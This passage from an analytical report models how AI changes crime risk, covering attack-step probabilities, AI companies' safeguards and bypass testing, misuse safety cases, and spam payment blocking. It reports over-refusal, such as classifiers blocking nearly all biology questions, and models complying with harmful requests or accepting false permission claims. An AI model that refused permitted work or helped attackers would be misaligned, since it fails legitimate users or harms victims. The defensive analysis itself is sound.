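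The chance of passing every step is the product of the chances of passing each one. Suppose a crime has four steps, which attackers pass with chances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose also that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does £20,000 of harm. All these numbers are invented.

| Change | Chance of success | Expected harm a year | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
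| None | 1.25% | £250,000 | 1 |
| The hard step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.25% | £1,250,000 | 5 |
| One easier step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.25% | £450,000 | 1.8 |
| Both | 11.25% | £2,250,000 | 9 |

Each change adds 0.4 to the chance of passing one step, but helping with the hard step raises the overall chance of success far more, because the ratio of the new chance to the old one determines the increase. Removing a step altogether multiplies overall success by at most one divided by the original chance of passing that step, which is 10 for the hard step and 2 for each of the others. An impressive demonstration of AI at a step that nine in ten attackers already pass is therefore weak evidence about future harm.

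The chance that a step fails is also different from its cost, which Google DeepMind used to find bottlenecks in hacking. A step can be expensive even if almost everyone who pays for it completes it.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Several steps may depend on the same skill. Suppose half of all attackers have a skill that gets them through all three of the 0.5 steps, and the other half fail at the first of them. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. An AI that supplied the skill to everyone would double it to 10 per cent. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would instead predict an eightfold increase, from 1.25 to 10 per cent.

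AI abilities also tend to improve together, which can cause the opposite mistake. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model good at creating malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If a new model raised all three of the 0.5 steps to 0.75, overall success would become 3.4 times as likely, although each step would have improved by only half. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. But estimating how the inputs are connected is a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs.

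Attackers may also be able to try again. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of passing a step on each try has a 52 per cent chance of passing it at least once in seven tries, so easy repetition can help as much as a much better method. This works only if a failure does little harm to the attacker and doesn't expose them. A swindler whose message goes unanswered can write to somebody else, but a would-be bomber who fails may well be arrested. Repetition also doesn't help someone who fails for the same reason every time.

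An obstacle matters less than it seems to if attackers have another way around it. Suppose one route through the hard step works 10 per cent of the time, a second works 40 per cent of the time, and attackers can try both. Their chance of passing the step is then 46 per cent. If AI raises the first route's success rate to 50 per cent, their chance rises to 70 per cent, about 1.5 times as high. Without the second route, it would have risen fivefold. Improving one of the easier steps to 90 per cent would help attackers more, so an analyst who overlooked the second route would also rank the steps in the wrong order.

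Finally, the number of attempts will probably change, partly because more victims become worth a thief's time when each attempt takes less effort. If a crime that succeeds five times as often attracts three times as many attempts, harm grows fifteenfold. But the new thieves would probably be less skilled than existing ones, which would lower the average chance of success, and victims would start to protect themselves. The formula leaves out all of these effects, and together they could easily matter more than the change in any one step.

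### Time as exposure

The longer an attack takes to prepare, the more chances other people have to notice it. If a plot has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month (another invented figure), 28 per cent of plots go undetected for twelve months and 73 per cent for three. Cutting the preparation from a year to three months would therefore let 2.6 times as many plots reach the attack, even if no step became easier.

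Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, estimated how long plots to attack Americans lasted. He found 35 that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, 28 in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempted one. Court papers seldom give a clear starting date, so he looked for the earliest and latest plausible dates, and found them for 30 of the plots. For example, one conspiracy in a California prison began between December 2004 and May 2005 and ended in August 2005, so it lasted between three and a half and nine months.

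Kaplan estimates that plots last 270 days on average, with a standard error of about 40 days, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 190 to 350 days. Individual plots vary far more, and he estimates that 95 per cent of them last between 33 and 750 days.

A constant monthly risk, like the one in the example, does not fit his data (p = 0.006). The data fit better if a plot has two phases, such as choosing a target and then arranging the attack, so that few plots end in the first weeks. On his fitted curve, about 85 per cent of plots are still in progress after three months and about 25 per cent after twelve. The early months are safer for a plotter than a constant risk would imply, and saving time later would help more.

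These durations do not show how long an attack takes to prepare. Most of the plots ended because the police intervened, and some might have continued for years otherwise. Kaplan also left out plots that ended on their own. The risk of exposure also depends on what a plotter does with the time. In START's data, talking to other people exposed plots much more often than acquiring the means did, so a month of reading alone is probably less risky than a week of looking for helpers.

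Kaplan used the average length of a plot to estimate how many were under way at any moment. In a steady state, that number equals the number that start each year multiplied by how long they last in years. With 3.06 datable plots a year lasting 0.74 years each, about 2.3 were in progress at a time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.6), or 2.6 after allowing for the five he could not date. By the same formula, if AI halved the length of plots and the same number started each year, police would find half as many in progress, even while more of them were reaching the attack.

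### A model of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is one of the first attempts to put real estimates into a model of this kind. The team, led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, built nine models for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars. The models have the same form as the invented example, except that they split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

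The researchers chose their steps from the 14 tactics then listed in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack and they had not already counted its effect elsewhere. Each step either succeeds or fails, and an attacker has to pass them all. The researchers asked for the chance of passing each step given success at the one before, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

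Their fullest published example is ransomware against small companies. These are the four hardest technical steps for a gang without AI:

| Step | Most likely chance | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 50–80% |

Five further steps each have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of success, and multiplying the chances for all nine steps gives an overall chance of 6.4 per cent. With ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang and a loss of about $0.8 million per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year. But small uncertainties about each step compound. The low ends of all nine ranges give an overall chance of 0.1 per cent, and the high ends give 43 per cent. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but a single figure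 like 6.4 per cent does not show how uncertain the result is.

For these starting values, the researchers used reports from security companies, government agencies and the press, and had an expert review each model. The sources often disagreed: two suggested that about 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay, while a large survey put the share above half. The researchers checked their result against ransom income. Scaled up to all the gangs they thought were active, it implied about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from a published global figure of $813 million. This is reassuring about the total they got by multiplying the factors, but errors in the separate factors could still cancel out.

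### How the researchers estimated the effect of AI

There are no records of how much AI changes the chance of passing each step, so Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine took part. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), notes that other safety-critical fields also use expert estimates where data are lacking. The researchers described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve in one of two hacking tests, then asked how likely a gang with that system would be to pass a given step. The experts answered, discussed their reasons and answered again.

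Collecting estimates from human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-company model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. When they compared the two approaches on the small-company model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

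In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. It appeared to reduce the loss from state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled groups, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the starting estimates, which lowered the averages. The apparent reduction may therefore be partly due to a flaw in the method. No single factor explained the increases across all the models.

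For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers give a 90 per cent range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year with late-2025 AI, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with a system able to solve every task in both tests. Comparing these ranges with the $102 million would not show the effect of AI, because that figure is a simple multiplication, while the ranges come from a simulation that drew 100,000 random combinations of the estimates. The human experts were less certain than the simulated ones, so even these very wide ranges are probably too narrow.

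Several experts doubted that a lack of technical skill was what kept new gangs out of ransomware, because established groups demand deposits from new partners and victims take a known name more seriously. Others thought ransoms would not grow much, since gangs already ask for roughly what a company can afford. A better hacking tool would leave these limits in place.

### Objections to the estimates

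The experts found the task hard. One gave an estimate for a gang with AI that was three times lower than the figure for a gang without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The hacking tests were also a poor guide to some steps. The researchers had no test of negotiation, so they predicted success at extracting a ransom using a test that includes code-breaking puzzles. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using simulated experts is circular, because it relies on AI to estimate the dangers of AI.

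A more basic objection is that the detailed questions may not be worth asking. Commenting on SaferAI's post about the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic named Fabien argued that experts would give a more accurate estimate if they were given a description of an AI system and asked directly for the annual damage. Experts answering that question can consider that attacks multiply when they become profitable, that defenders spend more when losses rise, and that governments may intervene. In his view, experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about the model, and the procedure hides that disagreement.

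SaferAI's researchers replied that people find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each be imagining a different attack. They cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the answers, though they accepted that it might not apply here. A single total also doesn't show which step the risk comes from. They conceded that assuming fixed attack rates and defences was probably the biggest weakness of their models, and they hope to use broad estimates to check the detailed ones.

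Asking experts directly also leaves the answer uncertain. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports expert estimates for worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. When the experts assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary.

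Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. Aguirre and colleagues directly measured what people could do with chatbots. But Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage, and that trials can test only existing AI systems.

### Ranking steps and predicting totals

SaferAI defends its project with the example of nuclear power. In 1975 American regulators published the first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances of its component failures. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1979 the regulators partly rejected them. But the study had also found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such minor events. This suggests that a model can rank risks usefully even when its numbers are disputed,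 but attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour when an attack becomes more rewarding.

A model can rank steps by how surprising it is that an attacker passes them. Each step's share of the total surprise is the logarithm of the attacker's chance of passing it, divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the steps. In the invented example, the hard step's share is 53 per cent and each of the others' is 16 per cent. In the small-company model, based on the human experts' answers, gaining higher privileges was a bigger bottleneck than moving between machines for a gang without AI. Late-2025 AI reversed that order. A defender who kept guarding the old bottleneck might be spending money in the wrong place.

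Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the SaferAI models, think that such rankings can be useful even when the totals are not. Two models might give very different annual losses but rank the same defence as the most helpful of three. That is reasonable, provided the rankings don't match merely because the models rely on the same experts or omit the same substitute route.

Totals are much harder to defend. Nobody has checked the SaferAI models against real incidents, and Jackson and colleagues point out that for catastrophes there are no past cases to check against. The estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months,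 and later AI models did better still. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The risk models are better for exposing assumptions, because someone who disagrees with a result can say which number they would change.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, since determined people could still get round the protections on leading models in 2025. If a safeguard instead kept nine in ten attackers from using the AI that raised the hard step's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, the average chance of success overall would be 1.75 per cent, and harm would grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of five. The safeguard would prevent nine-tenths of the increase, but none of the harm that attackers could already cause without AI.

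## Which steps can AI companies guard, and how well?

AI companies can put a safeguard at almost any step where an attacker uses their systems, but some steps are much more worth guarding than others. A step is worth guarding if attackers need it, if they would find it hard to replace, and if AI makes it noticeably easier. The company must also be able to tell misuse from honest use, and blocking the step should cause honest customers little trouble. Few steps pass all five tests, so in practice a company uses the tests to decide which steps to guard first.

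### Two stages of hacking compared

General research on a target means finding out about an organisation, its staff and the systems it exposes to the internet. Late-stage operational help means helping an attacker who is already inside a network, for example to move between machines or copy data out. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Test | General research on a target | Late-stage operational help |
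|---|---|---|
| Do attackers need it? | Usually | Usually, if they want to steal data or demand a ransom |
| Is it hard to replace? | No, search engines and ordinary tools also work | Fairly, because it takes skill |
| Does AI help? | Yes, it saves a lot of time | Yes, and increasingly |
| Can the company recognise misuse? | Rarely | Often, though hired testers do similar work |
| What does blocking cost honest users? | A lot | Little, except for security professionals |

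Research on the target accounted for about a fifth of the cost of the famous attacks in Google DeepMind's survey, so AI can save attackers a lot at this step. But salespeople, journalists and the target's own security staff ask the same questions. An AI company that blocked those questions would annoy many customers, and attackers could still do the research more slowly by other means.

Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, follow a similar logic. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work such as building ransomware or stealing data, because this helps attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers breaking into a network and moving through it, which professional testers do every day with the owner's permission. "Low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often allows, covers research from public sources.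 The benign category includes ordinary debugging.

Anthropic also prohibits writing malicious software, even though this step comes early in an attack. It was the most expensive stage in DeepMind's survey, and few honest customers need it. How well a company can guard a step therefore depends less on when the step happens than on whether honest people also need help with it.

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts supports focusing on attackers' activity inside networks. Guru and colleagues found that accounts using AI to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The most common techniques were about as frequent among the riskiest accounts as among the least risky, so they did little to distinguish the two groups. This pattern is partly a result of the scoring, which gives extra weight to activities such as moving between machines, but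 it is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first.

After the study, Anthropic extended its automated checks to the techniques associated with high scores and began developing ways to spot an agent that runs many stages of an attack by itself. Its most capable models now block prohibited requests as they arrive. Security professionals who need help with riskier work can apply to a verification programme.

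Fraud is harder to guard against in this way because it relies mainly on persuasive writing. A message asking an employee to make a payment can look much the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a finance department. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mai and colleagues found that models almost always refused openly criminal questions about identity theft, many of which were technical, but were slightly more willing to help with romance scams and with impersonating a chief executive.

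### What each layer adds

Companies use several safeguards together because each one misses things. Each layer replaces some of the natural friction that AI removes:

| Layer | How it works | Friction it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | The chance that a helper says no |
| Classifiers | Separate AI systems screen requests and answers | Skill and time |
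| Monitoring | Automated systems look for patterns across sessions and accounts | Exposure |
| Bans | The company closes the account | The time and cost of starting again |
| Identity checks | Customers prove who they are | Exposure, and the cost of a new account |
| Vetted access | Only approved professionals get the less restricted model | The need for other people's trust |

Trained refusal is part of the model, so it can change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. Written safety instructions in Anthropic's own app improved the results. A model can also stop refusing harmful requests but keep the polite language of safety training. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one altered model advised a user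 to be "authentic and honest" while supplying material for fake dating profiles.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. One may check a request before the model sees it, and another may read the request and the answer together. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user receives a notice and a less capable Anthropic model answers instead, so an honest customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

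Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the boundary should then reach only low-risk material, but the margin also blocks honest users who want that material.

A ban does little if the person can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI closed her first one. Identity checks make bans more effective, but companies do not yet know their customers very well. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

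### Following a task across many requests

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss an attacker who spreads a harmful plan across several ordinary-looking requests. A burglar might similarly ask one neighbour when a family goes on holiday, another who keeps the spare key and a third whether the dog is friendly. Each question sounds ordinary, but anyone who heard all three might worry.

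Bayes' theorem, which Herley used to show how hard it is to find worthwhile victims, also shows why a user's whole sequence of requests is more informative than any one of them. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as other users to make each of four kinds of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 20,000. After all four, it is about 1 in 160, because the odds have risen by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625.

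Even then, about 159 of every 160 people with that pattern are innocent. The calculation also treats the four requests as unrelated, but a professional security tester who makes one will probably make the others. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, and the false alarms will fall mainly on people in a few occupations.

A model can sometimes notice a suspicious pattern within one conversation, but not reliably. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one model refused a question about fraud after reasoning that "this progression strongly indicates malicious intent rather than legitimate security testing". When the researchers ran the same conversation again, the model gave technical details. A model that sees only one conversation also cannot connect it with others.

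To monitor across sessions and accounts, a company has to keep the conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and data extortion may become visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, the company has by default kept everything customers send to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days. The change mainly affected business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

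By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These rules limit who can look, but the customer still has to trust another company with the data.

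Many banks, law firms and health companies found that difficult. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rules still apply to non-enterprise subscribers.

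The compromise suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as when somebody steals an employee's login. The customer then has good reason to act on the warning and can judge better than Anthropic whether the activity was legitimate. If the customer were itself responsible for the misuse, warning it would achieve little, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic choosing eligible customers carefully.

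### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype classifier that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, but a revised version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that adds probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity, and needs a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that made it answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, but an attacker might be satisfied with fewer or vaguer answers.

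Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects and intervene more often. At launch, Anthropic said they were active in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. An outside testing partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none of them. An external bounty programme found no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

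People have bypassed safeguards on leading models, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. It says it aims to make the remaining bypasses take so much time and so many resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. After Amazon researchers reported a gap in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that closed it in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

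### Who pays for the caution

An average refusal rate hides how unevenly refusals fall across users. A virologist may get them all day, while a novelist may never get one. If a system instead refused one request in 2,000 at random, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal, which would be a minor nuisance.

Fable 5's safeguards have hindered biologists the most, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a revised classifier had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. People could ask about symptoms and laboratory results much more freely. But the model still passed questions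 about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker one, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

These blocks are hard to narrow because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can also describe harmful work as ordinary research. However good the classifier becomes, the content of a request may not be enough to tell whether the work is harmful.

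Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards so that they would block fewer harmless requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because people cannot easily probe it. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, saying users should know what safeguards are in place and why. It warned that visible safeguards would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

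Vetted access deals with the problem by checking the person instead of the request. The same question about a network can serve an attack or legitimate security work, depending on who asks it and who gave permission. A model can't check a contract, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than another recent model to accept claims of permission it could not verify. With vetted access, the company can ask for evidence before the user's first request.

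By November 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. OpenAI has a comparable scheme and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

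OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. This rule is easy to apply and probably keeps out most impostors, but it excludes capable researchers at small laboratories that have no agreement. Vetting has to continue after approval, since an approved organisation can lose a password or hire the wrong person.

### Measuring a safeguard by the effort it adds

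A safeguard that people can bypass may still prevent harm if bypassing it takes more time than the AI's help would save. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A company can argue that its model is incapable of giving dangerous help, or that its safeguards stop people from getting it. The first argument is becoming unavailable for leading models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

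Clymer and colleagues therefore construct the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer, which has to show that expected large-scale harm stays below a set threshold when its AI assistant has safeguards. The example concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts them as making an "attempt" if they spend more than two weeks trying to cause such harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. The developer then pays a team of testers to get answers to these requests and records how long each tester takes. The testers should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices they stand in for. Constant bans would interrupt this test, so a second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's results.

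The next step turns the added time into an estimate of harm:

uplift = attempts per year × damage per success × (P with the guarded AI − P without it)

P is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. In the paper's notation, it is the integral of p(t) × f(t), where p(t) is the chance of success, which rises with the time t spent, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying.

The formula represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 useful requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days with an AI model that has no safeguards. If getting past safeguards adds 50 days, the total is 70 days. If 60 per cent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10 per cent for 70, the safeguards turn away five-sixths of those who would otherwise have got that far. This extends Clarke's old argument about effort by including the size of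 the discouraged group in the formula.

The model rests on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | AI agents may shorten the work |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | Easier attacks may attract more people |
| Attempts are independent | People may share what they learn |
| AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI may also encourage someone, and monitoring may frighten them |
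| Safeguards don't change which requests people make, or their order | People may change their plans when they meet a block |
| People make a fixed number of requests a day, and more would not help | An agent may make use of many more |

The researchers argue that a developer can allow for these errors by choosing cautious estimates, such as more attempts than it expects. This is reasonable, but they warn that a model that is too pessimistic may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

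A safeguard can also weaken after release, when many more people start looking for gaps. The imaginary developer keeps testing and promises to correct any dangerous decline within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards failed suddenly and completely, so a month was soon enough.

That timetable suits a project that takes a novice months, but it is too slow for hacking, where agents have already helped steal login details en masse in under six hours. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast threats, and consider their method hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests or that people can cause in many different ways. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious bypasses, which is closer to the speed needed to counter hacking.

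Anthropic has also drafted a scale for grading individual bypasses from 0 to 4. A bypass gets a higher grade the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of task it works for, the less effort it needs and the easier it is for others to find. Companies can use the scale to decide what to fix first, and the safety case to judge whether the whole system is good enough. Both treat a safeguard as something that slows attackers down and makes them spend more, which is more realistic than judging it by whether anyone has ever got past it.

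### The limit set by open-weight models

A company's classifiers, monitoring and bans do not affect someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are some months behind the leading closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay attackers' access to an ability by only months if open-weight developers later match it.

The gap between Fable 5 and open-weight models depends on the task. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' report about Fable 5, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is known for releasing its Kimi models as open weights. The work in the report was routine, so the result does not show that such a model could match Fable 5 on the hardest tasks, which Anthropic most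 wants to guard.

On Anthropic's scale, the severity of a bypass depends partly on what other tools can do. In Anthropic's example, a bypass leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since blocking a model from giving an answer that is available everywhere protects nobody.

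The same reasoning can make a safety case look better as the world gets more dangerous. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, a guarded model's uplift depends on the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the model and without it. A capable open-weight model raises the chance of success without the guarded model, so the guarded model's uplift falls even though total harm has grown. A company could then correctly report that its product adds little risk, but that would not mean the overall risk is low.

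Companies can try to slow the spread of these abilities. One way to build a cheaper rival is distillation, or training a new model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with its models, and warns that the copies could reach the public without suitable safeguards. So when a request to Fable 5 appears to be part of such an attempt, its classifiers send the request to a weaker model.

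Defenders can use the delay to repair software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software, months before it released a guarded model of that class to the public. Attackers can't later use an open-weight model to exploit the flaws that these groups fix in that time.

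## Which obstacles lie outside the AI model, and do attackers get round them?

People who run an AI model on their own computers can avoid an AI company's safeguards, but they still depend on businesses outside the AI industry. A fraudster, for example, needs somewhere to receive money, and a bank can block a suspicious payment without knowing whether the fraudster used a closed model, an open-weight one or none at all.

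But each outside control covers only a few crimes. A model's safeguards can cover fraud, hacking and weapons at once, whereas a payment check doesn't stop someone who wants to destroy data. Attackers may also find another supplier. The best evidence on whether they do comes from research on the spam email trade, done about ten years before chatbots became popular.

### Following spam to the bank

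Most work against spam in 2010 tried to block the messages. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined everything else the spam business needed. By then most spammers were advertisers working on commission. An "affiliate programme" designed the online shop, took the payments and arranged delivery, and the spammer received 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. Thousands of shops could therefore depend on a few programmes, and several programmes could depend on one bank.

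From August to October 2010 the researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam. The links came from security companies and from infected computers the researchers were monitoring. Their software visited the sites and grouped pages that looked alike. They focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. About 365 million of the links led to such shops, which belonged to just 45 programmes.

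The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The sellers' banks put through 76 of them, and the company that issued the cards could tell the researchers which banks these were. To limit legal and ethical problems, the team bought only non-prescription products and software it already had a licence for. No programme received more than $277.

| What the seller needed | How concentrated it was | How easily the seller could replace it |
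|---|---|---|
| A website name | One company had registered almost 40% of the names | About 900 accredited companies sold names, many for under $1 |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of companies offered hosting, at low cost |
| Goods to send | 13 suppliers sent the physical goods | Suppliers were probably plentiful |
| A bank to take card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | A new account took days or weeks of checks, plus fees |

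The 76 purchases involved only 13 banks. The 95 per cent figure weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, so it is a share of the spam, not of the money. It also assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true in all but two cases.

Where to intervene depended on how easily spammers could replace what they lost, as well as on market concentration. The leading seller of website names also had a large share, but a spammer who lost one name could buy another within minutes. Replacing a bank was much harder. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and the researchers found no middleman who would open an account in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

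Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a list. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list up to date, and they thought it could be updated faster than a seller could open a new account. When they wrote, nobody had tried this on this trade, although American banks already blocked some payments for online gambling.

### What happened when the payments stopped

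In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and raised the fines. Trademark owners had also agreed a quicker complaints procedure with the card networks. An owner could make a test purchase and report the seller, and the network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act. Some owners began using the procedure heavily in November 2011, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

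In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) spent two years following 25 programmes that sold medicines and 15 that sold pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes. In all but a few cases, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

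| Next order | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but most found another one. Programmes selling medicines were no more likely to lose the ability to take payments if they had received a complaint than if they hadn't. Among software sellers, a complaint doubled the share that lost it, but that result is based on six accounts out of 16. Judging by this table alone, cutting off an account mainly moved sellers from one bank to another.

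The moves were expensive, however. Banks that accepted such risky customers commonly held back 10 per cent of the customers' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account would probably lose this money, which could exceed $1 million in many cases. It also lost sales while it looked for another bank.

In the software trade these costs seem to have been decisive. One large software company complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. In late November a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. Someone posted a week later that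 all the programmes had closed, but that was an exaggeration, since at least two kept their banks after they stopped selling the complaining company's products.

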